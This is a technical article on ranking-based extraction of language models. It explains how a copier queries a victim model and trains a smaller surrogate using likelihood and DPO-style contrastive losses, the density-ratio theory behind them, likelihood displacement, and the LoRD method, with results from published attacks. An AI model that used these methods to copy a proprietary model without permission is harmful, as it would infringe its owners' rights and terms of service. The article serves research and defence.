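# Ranking-based model extraction: copying a language model by contrasting better and worse responses

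## Copying a language model from its answers

Model extraction means reproducing a machine-learning model's behaviour from its answers. The copier sends prompts to the model, collects the answers and trains a second model on these prompt-answer pairs. The copier needs no access to the original's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Security researchers call the original the victim model and the imitation a surrogate, a student, a local model or the copy.

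Copiers usually train the copy to make the victim model's answers more probable. Ranking-based extraction instead uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the better (positive) response relative to the worse (negative) one. The idea comes from preference training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) applied it to extraction in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, with what they believe was the first effective extraction method to account for that stage of the victim's training.

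*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the copying process into generating queries, collecting responses and training the copy. The survey also covers attacks that recover passages of the victim model's training data, or the hidden prompts companies use to configure their products. These attacks are also called "extraction", but they do not produce a copy of the model.

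Distillation uses the same techniques with permission. Developers routinely train a small "student" on the outputs of a large "teacher" to get a cheaper model. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared six extraction attacks in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, and three of them (SeqKD, SODA and GAD) come from papers about distillation. The difference between extraction and distillation is whether the licence, the terms of service and the law allow someone to train on the answers. Liu and colleagues ran their experiments on openly available models and state that their benchmark gives nobody permission to copy a model. Zhao and colleagues mention allegations, some of them contested, that AI developers have built products by copying commercial models.

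### What the copier can see and spend

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Providers differ in how many of these probabilities they return to the customer. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), a paper on leaks of training data, orders interfaces by this number, from zero, where the customer sees only the text, to the whole vocabulary. Liang and colleagues call access to probabilities "grey-box" and access to text alone "black-box". When they ran their experiments, GPT-3.5-turbo returned probabilities for at most five candidate tokens per position.

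Work on ranking-based extraction usually assumes text-only access. In Liu and colleagues' version, the copier may know public information about the victim's model family and purpose, but cannot see its parameters, hidden states, token probabilities or training data. Each query therefore yields one answer sampled from the victim's distribution, with no indication of how likely other answers were.

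The copier also has a query budget, the number of prompts it may send. Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *MeaeQ*, argue for keeping it small because calls cost money and frequent calls may trigger the victim's defences. Published budgets vary so widely that a method that works best with the smallest may not work best with the largest. Liang and colleagues used fewer than 100 queries per task in their main experiments, while Liu and colleagues used 1,000 as their standard and went up to 10,000. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, trained on 192,014 answers from GPT-5 Chat that other researchers had released.

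The copy is usually far smaller than the victim. Liu and colleagues copied a 70-billion-parameter model into an 8-billion-parameter one. Liang and colleagues also used an 8-billion-parameter copy, against a victim whose size they put at 175 billion parameters, and they note that earlier work had assumed the copy should be at least as large as its victim. A small copy is feasible because it starts as an openly available model that already writes fluent text.

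### Capability and fidelity

A copy can be judged on its capability, which is how well it performs tasks, and its fidelity, which is how closely its responses match the victim's. It can do well on one and badly on the other. In *Model Leeching*, Birch, Hackett and colleagues copied the question-answering ability of ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023, then planted a false sentence in a passage about the Amazon rainforest. When asked which organisation had made a certain prediction about the forest, both the victim and the copy answered "Stark Industries" instead of the correct Woods Hole Research Center. This shared mistake counts against the copy's capability but in favour of its fidelity.

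Where answers are short, both quantities are simple proportions. Dai and colleagues write the agreement between a victim $f_v$ and a copy $f_a$ over a set of test inputs $X$ as

$$\text{Agreement}(f_v,f_a)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf{1}\left[f_v(x)=f_a(x)\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. Accuracy has the same formula with the correct answer in place of $f_v(x)$.

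Long answers almost never match word for word, so Liu and colleagues measure fidelity with BERTScore, which compares two texts by the similarity of their words in context. Copies made by the Model Leeching method averaged 61.05% accuracy on six tests, within a tenth of a point of the best method, but had the lowest fidelity, 0.073 against 0.337 for plain imitation of the victim's answers. This is probably because Model Leeching trains only on the short answer extracted from each response and discards the victim's wording.

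Which measure matters depends on what the copier wants. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) ties accuracy to theft, where the copier wants a useful model, and fidelity to reconnaissance, where the copier wants a stand-in they can search for the victim's weaknesses. It also shows that a copier who learns from outputs cannot expect perfect fidelity, because random variation in training, even from the graphics processors alone, keeps two runs from producing identical models. Liang and colleagues use "fidelity" differently, to mean the copy's task score divided by the victim's, which is a measure of capability in the terms above.

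### From classifiers to chat models

Early extraction was closer to solving equations than to imitation. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked classifiers, models that assign an input to a category, on the cloud services of Amazon and BigML. They trained the victims themselves, in their own accounts. The services returned a confidence value along with each label, and for a logistic regression that value is $p=1/(1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)})$. Rearranged, this becomes

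$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b,$$

a linear equation in the unknown weights $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$. With $d$ input features there are $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ random queries are generally enough. In their case studies 650 to 4,013 queries produced copies that matched the victims on every input tested. Without confidence values the attacks still worked, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

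For larger models, attackers trained a copy instead of solving equations. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied services built on BERT, a language model that developers at the time adapted to tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. Even random strings of words worked as queries, and the most expensive attack cost about $500. On the sentiment task, the original model scored 93.1%, a copy trained on its probabilities scored 91.4%, and a copy trained only on its labels scored 91.3%. Krishna and colleagues concluded that hiding the probabilities is not a viable defence, at least for classifiers, where the label carries most of the information in the output.

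A translation system returns a whole sentence, so copying one is closer to copying a modern chat model. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, trained copies of the English–German systems of Google, Bing and Systran. The copies came within 0.6 points of the originals on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation, and the researchers estimated that the data could cost as little as $10. In a simulated attack, a copy and its victim were more alike than two models whose training differed only in the random seed. Wallace and colleagues explain that they could not use the standard distillation losses, which match the student's probabilities to the teacher's, because most interfaces withhold the teacher's probabilities.

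Birch and colleagues later imitated a chat model, ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo. They put a public set of reading-comprehension questions into a fixed template that instructed the model to give only the exact answer and the sentence containing it. The run took 48 hours, cost $50 and yielded 83,335 usable examples. Their best copy gave exactly the same answer as the victim 73% of the time. It answered correctly 75% of the time, compared with 74% for the victim. The attack extracted a narrow skill from a general model, and the copy was still trained to reproduce the victim's output.

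### Plain likelihood training

The loss behind that kind of imitation starts from the probability of a whole response. Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ a response of $N$ tokens, $y_1,\dots,y_N$. The copy, with parameters $\theta$, gives each token a probability that depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it, written $y_{<j}$. The probability of the response is the product of these, and its logarithm is therefore a sum:

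$$\log P_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log P_\theta(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j}).$$

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36 and a log-probability of about −1.02. Log-probabilities are never positive, so longer responses tend to have lower ones.

Plain likelihood training adjusts $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log P_\theta\!\left(y_i^{\text{vic}}\mid x_i\right),$$

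where $B$ is the query budget and $y_i^{\text{vic}}$ is the victim's answer to prompt $x_i$. The literature also calls this maximum likelihood estimation (MLE), supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or, in distillation, sequence-level knowledge distillation (SeqKD). It needs nothing but text, and critics charge it with two weaknesses.

One problem is that the data contain no examples of what the copy should avoid. Liang and colleagues point out that the loss depends only on the probability of the victim's token and does not explicitly constrain the probabilities of other tokens. Suppose the victim completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and the copy gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6. The loss is $-\log 0.6\approx 0.51$ whether the remaining 0.4 goes to "Lyon", which is an error, or to "the", which could begin a good answer.

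This criticism is somewhat overstated. Probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of "Paris" must lower that of another token. In practice, likelihood training pushes down every other token, and pushes the likelier ones down harder, but it doesn't separate the wrong alternatives from the harmless ones. Unlimited answers would solve this problem, because the harmless alternatives would appear among the victim's answers and the errors mostly would not. Liang and colleagues accept that likelihood training reaches the victim's distribution with enough samples, but their objection is that it works poorly with few queries. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens there are $V^{N}$ possible responses of length $N$, and each query reveals one. A copy that sees few of them may memorise those and generalise poorly, which they call preference overfitting.

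The other weakness is that the copy learns only to continue the victim's text. In the sum above, it predicts token $y_j$ after the victim's tokens $y_{<j}$, but in use it has to continue its own tokens, including its mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A rough calculation shows why it could matter. If a copy had a 1% chance at each token of straying into text unlike anything the victim writes, only about 13% of its 200-token responses would never stray.

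Ma and colleagues describe the same problem, observing that SeqKD trains the student only on the teacher's trajectories. The natural remedy is on-policy training, in which the student learns from responses sampled from its current version. But the established likelihood-based versions of this training need the teacher's probabilities for those responses, which text-only access does not provide. Both criticisms are based on the form of the loss, and benchmark results give them only mixed support.

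### Preference training and the Bradley–Terry model

Developers of chat models faced a related problem, because example answers alone do not show a model which of its own responses people would dislike. They solved it with preference training, in which annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single score $r(x,y)$.

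A comparison contains no score, so the developer needs an assumption that links the two. The usual one is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It takes the chance of preferring $y^+$ to $y^-$ to be

$$P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three gives 0.95. Only the difference counts, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing. The reward model learns by making the annotators' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising, over all the pairs,

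$$-\log\sigma\!\left(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\right).$$

For one pair, this loss is about 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.05 when the positive response scores three points higher, and 3.05 when it scores three points lower. If $d$ is the positive's score minus the negative's, the gradient of the loss with respect to $d$ has magnitude $1-\sigma(d)$. Pairs that the reward model still ranks the wrong way round therefore affect training most, and those it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost no effect.

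Reinforcement learning then uses the scores. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A reward model is only an approximation of human judgement, and a language model free to chase its scores can drift into strange text, so the objective includes a penalty:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left[P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right].$$

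Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over responses sampled from the model, and $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) combines the reward model and the reinforcement learning into a single loss on pairs.

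Liang and colleagues argue that likelihood training is a poor match for victims that went through preference training, because it maximises the probability of one answer, whereas preference training widened the gap between two answers. That mismatch alone doesn't justify abandoning likelihood training. A copier wants the victim's distribution over answers, however the victim came by it, and likelihood training approaches that distribution as answers accumulate. The stronger case for contrasting responses is that it helps when budgets are small and lets the copy learn from its own mistakes.

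The copier has neither the annotators' comparisons nor the victim's reward model, so it must get preference pairs from elsewhere. Ma and colleagues treat the victim's answer as the better response and the student's as the worse one, then train a scoring model on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

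## What a contrastive objective teaches the copy

The simplest way to contrast a positive response $y^+$ with a negative response $y^-$ to the same prompt $x$ is to maximise the difference between their log-probabilities under the copy:

$$\log P_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\log P_\theta(y^-\mid x).$$

This difference in log-probability has no maximum. Suppose the copy gives the positive response a probability of 0.5 and the negative one 0.1, a difference of 1.6. If the positive response stays at 0.5, lowering the negative one to 0.001 raises the difference to 6.2, and lowering it to one in a million raises it to 13.1. Every further tenfold cut adds 2.3. Training can therefore keep lowering the probability of an already improbable response indefinitely, and because all responses depend on the same parameters, this can damage the rest of the copy's writing.

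Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, train a model to prefer human answers to its own earlier ones. They reject the plain difference between the two answers' scores as an objective because it drives the earlier answer's score towards minus infinity. Liang and colleagues start from the same difference, warn that training on it alone may not converge, and add a clipped term and a sigmoid.

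Clipping caps the difference, and beyond the cap the gradient is zero. A sigmoid instead shrinks the gradient gradually as the difference grows, as in the logistic loss $-\log\sigma(\cdot)$ from preference training. For a single pair, this loss keeps falling without reaching zero, so the sigmoid slows the difference's growth but doesn't stop it. Stopping it requires an opposing term, which could be a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

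### Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) combines the sigmoid with the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the reinforcement-learning objective of preference training, with its penalty of strength $\beta$. For any reward function, the best possible model is

$$P^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,P_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

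where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If $\beta=0.5$ and one response scores a point higher than another, its odds against the other are $e^2\approx7.4$ times what they were under the reference model.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by solving for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{P^*(y\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

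The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. The language model can then serve as its own reward model, with the score

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Putting this score into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

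Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\;\sigma\!\left(\hat r_\theta(x,y^-)-\hat r_\theta(x,y^+)\right)\left[\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y^-\mid x)\right].$$

Training moves against this gradient, so the first term in the square brackets raises the probability of the positive response, as plain likelihood training would. The second term lowers the probability of the negative response, which plain likelihood training never does explicitly. In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the victim's answers as positives and the copy's own first attempts as negatives, and they describe the two terms as imitation and suppression.

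The sigmoid in front of the brackets is the same weight as in reward-model training, and it is again larger for pairs the model ranks in the wrong order. It starts at 0.5 because both scores are zero when training begins from the reference model. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, the model could degenerate.

The factor $\beta$ scales each training step and determines how far the probabilities must move before the weight becomes small. Suppose the log-probability gap between the two responses has widened by 10 in favor of the positive response since training began. With $\beta=1$, the positive response leads by 10 points and the weight is 0.00005, so training on that pair has practically stopped. With $\beta=0.1$, the lead is 1 point and the weight is 0.27, so the gap keeps growing.

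The same response can be the positive in some pairs and the negative in others. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step raises a response's probability when it wins more often than the model's current scores imply. Training therefore settles where the implied and actual win rates agree.

### The best score is a density ratio

In extraction, the actual win rates depend on where the responses come from. The copier draws each positive response from the victim's distribution $\tau(y\mid x)$ and each negative from a distribution $q(y\mid x)$, and no human judges them.

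Take two responses to one prompt, $a$ and $b$. A pair with $a$ as the positive and $b$ as the negative turns up with probability $\tau(a)q(b)$, and the opposite pair with probability $\tau(b)q(a)$. If $d=r(a)-r(b)$ is the difference in their scores, these pairs contribute

$$-\tau(a)q(b)\log\sigma(d)-\tau(b)q(a)\log\sigma(-d)$$

to the Bradley–Terry loss. The first term pushes $d$ up and the second pushes it down. They balance where

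$$\sigma(d)=\frac{\tau(a)q(b)}{\tau(a)q(b)+\tau(b)q(a)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=\log\frac{\tau(a)}{q(a)}-\log\frac{\tau(b)}{q(b)}.$$

A single formula satisfies this condition for every pair of responses at once:

$$r^*(x,y)=\log\frac{\tau(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is any constant for the prompt. The loss is convex, so this is the global minimum. Ma and colleagues prove the result as the first theorem of their analysis of distillation from text alone.

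The score measures how typical a response is of the victim compared with the source of the negatives. A response that the victim writes ten times as often as that source scores 2.3 points above one that both write equally often. The score reflects quality only indirectly, so a mistake that the victim and the copy make equally often neither raises nor lowers it, even if a human reader would object. Changing the source of the negatives also changes the score for the same victim, which is why Ma and colleagues experiment with mixing in responses from earlier versions of the copy.

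The theorem assumes a finite set of responses, unlimited pairs, a score function that can take any value, and a positive probability for every response under both $\tau$ and $q$. Under the last condition, every response appears as both a positive and a negative, so training pushes its score both ways, which a single pair does not do. If $q(a)$ were zero, $a$ would never appear as a negative, nothing would push $d$ down, and the gap would grow without limit. Real data come close to this case, since a long response rarely appears twice, let alone in both roles. A scoring network can still learn moderate scores because it scores similar responses similarly, and some of those are positives and some negatives.

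### Forward and reverse divergence

A copier who has trained such a score can use it as a reward. In a policy-gradient step, the basic update of reinforcement learning, the copy writes responses, and training raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its score. If the negatives come from the copy in its current state, then $q=P_\theta$ and the expected step is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{\tau(y\mid x)}{P_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=-\nabla_\theta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left[P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\tau(\cdot\mid x)\right].$$

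The constant $c(x)$ drops out because the average of $\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta$ over the copy's own responses is zero. The right-hand side is the direction that most steeply reduces the reverse KL divergence, which is the divergence from copy to victim. A copier with text-only access can therefore train on-policy even though it never learns $\tau(y\mid x)$ for any response, because the score estimates the ratio from samples.

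The equality holds for a perfect score and a small step. Once the copy changes, $q$ is out of date and the copier has to retrain the score. If the score is frozen instead, the copy does best by putting all its probability on the response with the highest ratio. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) saw a version of this in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, where a copy trained with a frozen scoring model was writing overlong, uncharacteristic responses after about 300 steps. Their method and that of Ma and colleagues rescale the scores within each group of responses to a prompt, so real updates follow the formula only roughly.

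Plain likelihood training reduces the forward KL divergence, which runs from victim to copy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left[\tau\,\|\,P_\theta\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\tau}\left[\log\tau(y\mid x)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\tau}\left[\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

The first term doesn't depend on the copy, and the second is the average log-probability of the victim's answers, which likelihood training maximises. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) describes the same split for agents that learn from demonstrations. Behavioural cloning, which makes the demonstrated actions more likely, minimises the forward divergence. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a discriminator and uses it to build a reward, minimises the reverse divergence.

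Both divergences are zero when the copy matches the victim exactly, so a copy capable of a perfect match would have the same target either way. They differ when the copy must compromise. Suppose the victim splits its answers equally between two good ones and writes a garbled blend of them 1% of the time, and suppose that the copy's limited capacity leaves it only two options:

| | First good answer | Garbled blend | Second good answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
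|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.495 | – | – |
| Narrow copy | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Wide copy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.91 |

The forward divergence is lower for the wide copy. It averages over the victim's answers, so it heavily penalises the narrow copy for almost never producing the second good answer. This behaviour is called mode-covering, where a mode is a peak in the distribution. The reverse divergence averages over the copy's answers, so it penalises the wide copy for producing the blend a third of the time and is lower for the narrow copy. This behaviour is called mode-seeking.

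The reverse divergence can be surprisingly small even when the student misses a mode altogether. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, considers a student that can reproduce only one of several non-overlapping parts of its teacher's distribution. The reverse divergence is then $-\log$ of that part's share. For shares of 0.7 and 0.3 it is 0.36 and 1.20, so minimising it favours the larger part, and no term in the loss directly penalises the student for leaving out the other. Ye and colleagues found a similar effect in a toy experiment with ten possible outputs, where adversarial training concentrated the student's probability on the outputs it could reach, while likelihood training spread it over all ten.

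A small copy usually cannot match a large victim exactly, which is the best theoretical reason to expect the reverse divergence to make the copy more capable. It probably also makes the copy's answers less varied, which matters to a copier who wants the victim's whole range. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) argues that when the gap between student and teacher is too large, the reverse divergence behaves like the forward one and spreads out the student's probability. Its experiments with language models showed no such spreading on average, though it may still happen for some prompts.

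### How β changes the target

The density-ratio theorem also shows where DPO is heading when the victim supplies the positives. DPO's score is $\beta\log(P_\theta/P_{\text{ref}})$, and the best Bradley–Terry score is $\log(\tau/q)$ plus a constant. Setting them equal and solving for the copy gives

$$P^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;P_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\tau(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

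Chen, Deng and colleagues prove this formula for the case in which the reference model also writes the negatives.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The victim assigns them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference model, which also supplies the negatives, assigns them 0.2 and 0.8. The ratio $\tau/q$ is then 4 for A and 0.25 for B. With $\beta=0.5$ the exponent is 2, so the weights are $0.2\times16=3.2$ for A and $0.8\times0.0625=0.05$ for B. Scaled to sum to one, they are 0.985 and 0.015.

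| $\beta$ | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.985 | 0.015 |
| 0.1 | almost 1 | about 4 in a trillion |

The copy matches the victim only when $\beta=1$. A larger value moves it part of the way to the victim, and a smaller one makes it overshoot, exaggerating whatever distinguishes the victim from the copy. The concentration from overshooting is separate from mode-seeking, because it happens even when the copy has enough capacity to match the victim.

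If the negatives do not come from the reference model, DPO does not reproduce the victim's distribution even with $\beta=1$. Chen, Wang and colleagues take their negatives from the untouched copy, but their reference model is the copy after a first round of likelihood training. If that round had moved the reference model to (0.5, 0.5) in the example, the optimum for DPO with $\beta=1$ would be about (0.94, 0.06).

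Chen, Wang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, for which the formula predicts an almost total collapse onto one response. But they trained with DPO for a single pass over the data, at a low learning rate, and such a short run stops well before that collapse. In the example, the optimal gap between the two scores is $\log16\approx2.77$. To reach it, the copy's log-probability gap must shift by 2.77 with $\beta=1$, but by 27.7 with $\beta=0.1$. The gradient also weakens during training, as its weight shrinks and pairs with B as the positive increasingly offset those with A. The formula also lets each response's probability change independently, whereas a real network's responses share parameters. In practice, the length of training limits how narrow the copy becomes as much as $\beta$ does, so lowering $\beta$ and training for longer should make it narrower.

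Chen, Deng and colleagues train in rounds, and after each round the new model becomes both the reference and the source of negatives. A model that already matches its target doesn't change, because $\tau/q$ is then 1 for every response. The formula doesn't guarantee that training reaches the target, however. With $\beta=0.5$ in the example, a first round trained to its optimum overshoots to (0.985, 0.015), a second returns exactly to (0.2, 0.8), and the cycle repeats. The swings grow if $\beta$ is smaller and die out if it is larger. This fits Chen, Deng and colleagues' advice to increase $\beta$ for stability as the model nears its target.

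### Likelihood displacement

If a prompt had only two possible responses, A and B, any probability that B lost would go to A. A real prompt has a vast number of possible responses, and DPO's loss depends on just the two in the pair. Suppose the positive response's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.10 while the negative's falls from 0.20 to 0.001. The log-probability gap widens from 0.4 to 4.6 and the loss improves, but the copy writes the positive response a third as often, and the total probability of all other responses grows from 0.5 to 0.9.

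Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign when the probability moves to responses as good as the positive one, and catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones. They produced the effect with one prompt and one-token responses, although earlier work had blamed limited model capacity, long responses or large datasets. They trained three models to prefer one word to another as the reply to a statement. When they taught OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they taught Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the displacement was benign because the gains went mostly to variants such as "yes".

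The proposed explanation is geometric. A language model stores a vector for each token, and training on a pair moves the model in the direction of the positive token's vector minus the negative token's. The tokens whose vectors align best with this direction gain the most. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so the subtraction cancels much of what they share, and the remainder may point towards an unrelated or opposite word.

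For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure from the model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes at each position. If $H^+$ is the sum of these vectors over the positive response and $H^-$ the sum over the negative, the measure is

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2,$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product, and a higher value means more similar responses. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different values. The higher the value, the more the positives' probability fell, and in the groups with the lowest values it rose. Pal and colleagues, who proposed a variant called DPO-Positive, had suggested that the culprits are pairs that differ by only a few edits. Edit distance did not predict the effect in these experiments.

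Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more reliably, but both models refused less often. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, so lowering the probability of the negative response made refusals in general less likely. DPO can also reduce performance on tasks with few correct answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which it made models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

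*DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on test data as well as on the pairs used in training. *ACPO* (2026) found that in models that handle both images and text, the positive's score rose briefly and then declined, so a check early in training could miss the problem. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes much of the displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probabilities collapse, which lowers the probability of the whole response.

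In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to DPO's penalty. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the data. This penalty is smallest when each of those responses has $1/e$, or about 37%, of its reference probability. If some response outside the data scores at least as high as those in it, which is very likely, the optimum leaves every response in the data at or below that level. Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses a penalty that is smallest when the probability hasn't changed. In effect, it raises $\beta$ for a response as its probability falls. In their tests, it reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

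The usual remedy is simpler. Pal and colleagues and several other groups add a likelihood term for the positive response:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\log P_\theta(y^+\mid x),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the term's strength. DPO's own pull fades as the gap widens, but this term keeps pulling the positive up. In extraction the positive is often the victim's answer, and the added term is then plain likelihood training at reduced weight, which brings back some of the mode-covering behaviour of the forward divergence. In the refusal experiment, the added term prevented the drop in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses, by a length-adjusted version of the measure, raised the refusal rate further.

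That result suggests a risk specific to copying. Early in training, the victim's answers and the copy's are usually easy to tell apart, so lowering the probability of the copy's answers does little to lower the probability of the victim's. If the copier keeps sampling new negatives from the copy as it improves, the two models' answers become more alike and displacement becomes more likely.

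## Locality Reinforced Distillation, step by step

Liang, Ye and colleagues described a first version of Locality Reinforced Distillation (LoRD) in *Alignment-Aware Model Extraction Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024). Liang and colleagues presented the final version at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2025.

In LoRD, the copy normally generates both the positive and the negative response in each pair, although the more obvious method would be to use the victim's answer as the positive and the copy's response as the negative. The victim answers each prompt once, and the copier uses that answer to decide which of the copy's two responses is the positive. "Locality" refers to the idea that the positive response lies close to the victim's answer.

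This arrangement saves queries because one stored answer can be used to label any number of pairs, whereas asking the victim to judge the pairs would take a new query for each one. Liang and colleagues trained for 512 rounds, which they call periods, with one pair per prompt in each round. On translation tasks they sent the victim 16 prompts and used the 16 answers to guide the labelling of about 8,000 pairs.

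### One training period

Before training starts, the copier sends every prompt to the victim and stores the answers. Let $\theta_{t-1}$ be the copy's parameters at the end of the previous period and $\theta_t$ the parameters that the current period is changing. For each prompt $x$, one period goes as follows:

1. The copier takes two candidate responses that the copy wrote in the previous period.
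2. For each candidate $y$, the copier computes how much its log-probability has changed: $\Delta(y)=\log P_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)-\log P_{\theta_{t-1}}(y\mid x)$.
3. The candidate with the larger change becomes the positive response $y^+$, and the other becomes the negative response $y^-$.
4. If the positive response fails a threshold test, the victim's answer $y^{\text{vic}}$ takes its place.
5. The copier computes the loss from $y^+$, $y^-$ and $y^{\text{vic}}$ and updates the copy.

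At the start of each period, the copy also generates two new candidate responses per prompt to train on in the next period. Training is therefore nearly on-policy, since the responses come from the copy as it was about one period earlier.

Suppose the two candidates for a prompt have these log-probabilities:

| | Previous copy | Current copy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | −42.0 | −40.5 | +1.5 |
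| Candidate B | −38.0 | −38.4 | −0.4 |

A becomes the positive response because it is now about 4.5 times as probable as before, while B has lost a third of its probability. B is still about eight times as probable as A, but the label is based on the change in log-probability. That change depends on what the copy has learned since it first saw the victim's answers, whereas the level depends largely on the response's length and on what the copy had learned before then.

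### Why a change in probability can serve as a label

Suppose the copy takes one small training step of size $\eta$ that makes the victim's answer more probable. To a first approximation, the log-probability of any other response $y$ then changes by

$$\Delta(y)\approx\eta\,\big\langle\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y\mid x),\;\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y^{\text{vic}}\mid x)\big\rangle.$$

The inner product is large when the parameter changes that favour the victim's answer also favour $y$. This lets the copier measure how similar a candidate is to the victim's answer without a reward model or a human judge. But the measure is only as reliable as the copy's own representation of which texts are similar. If the victim translates a sentence as "The committee rejected the proposal", the wrong candidate "The committee accepted the proposal" shares more words with it than the correct "The panel turned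 the plan down", and the parameter changes could favour the wrong candidate more.

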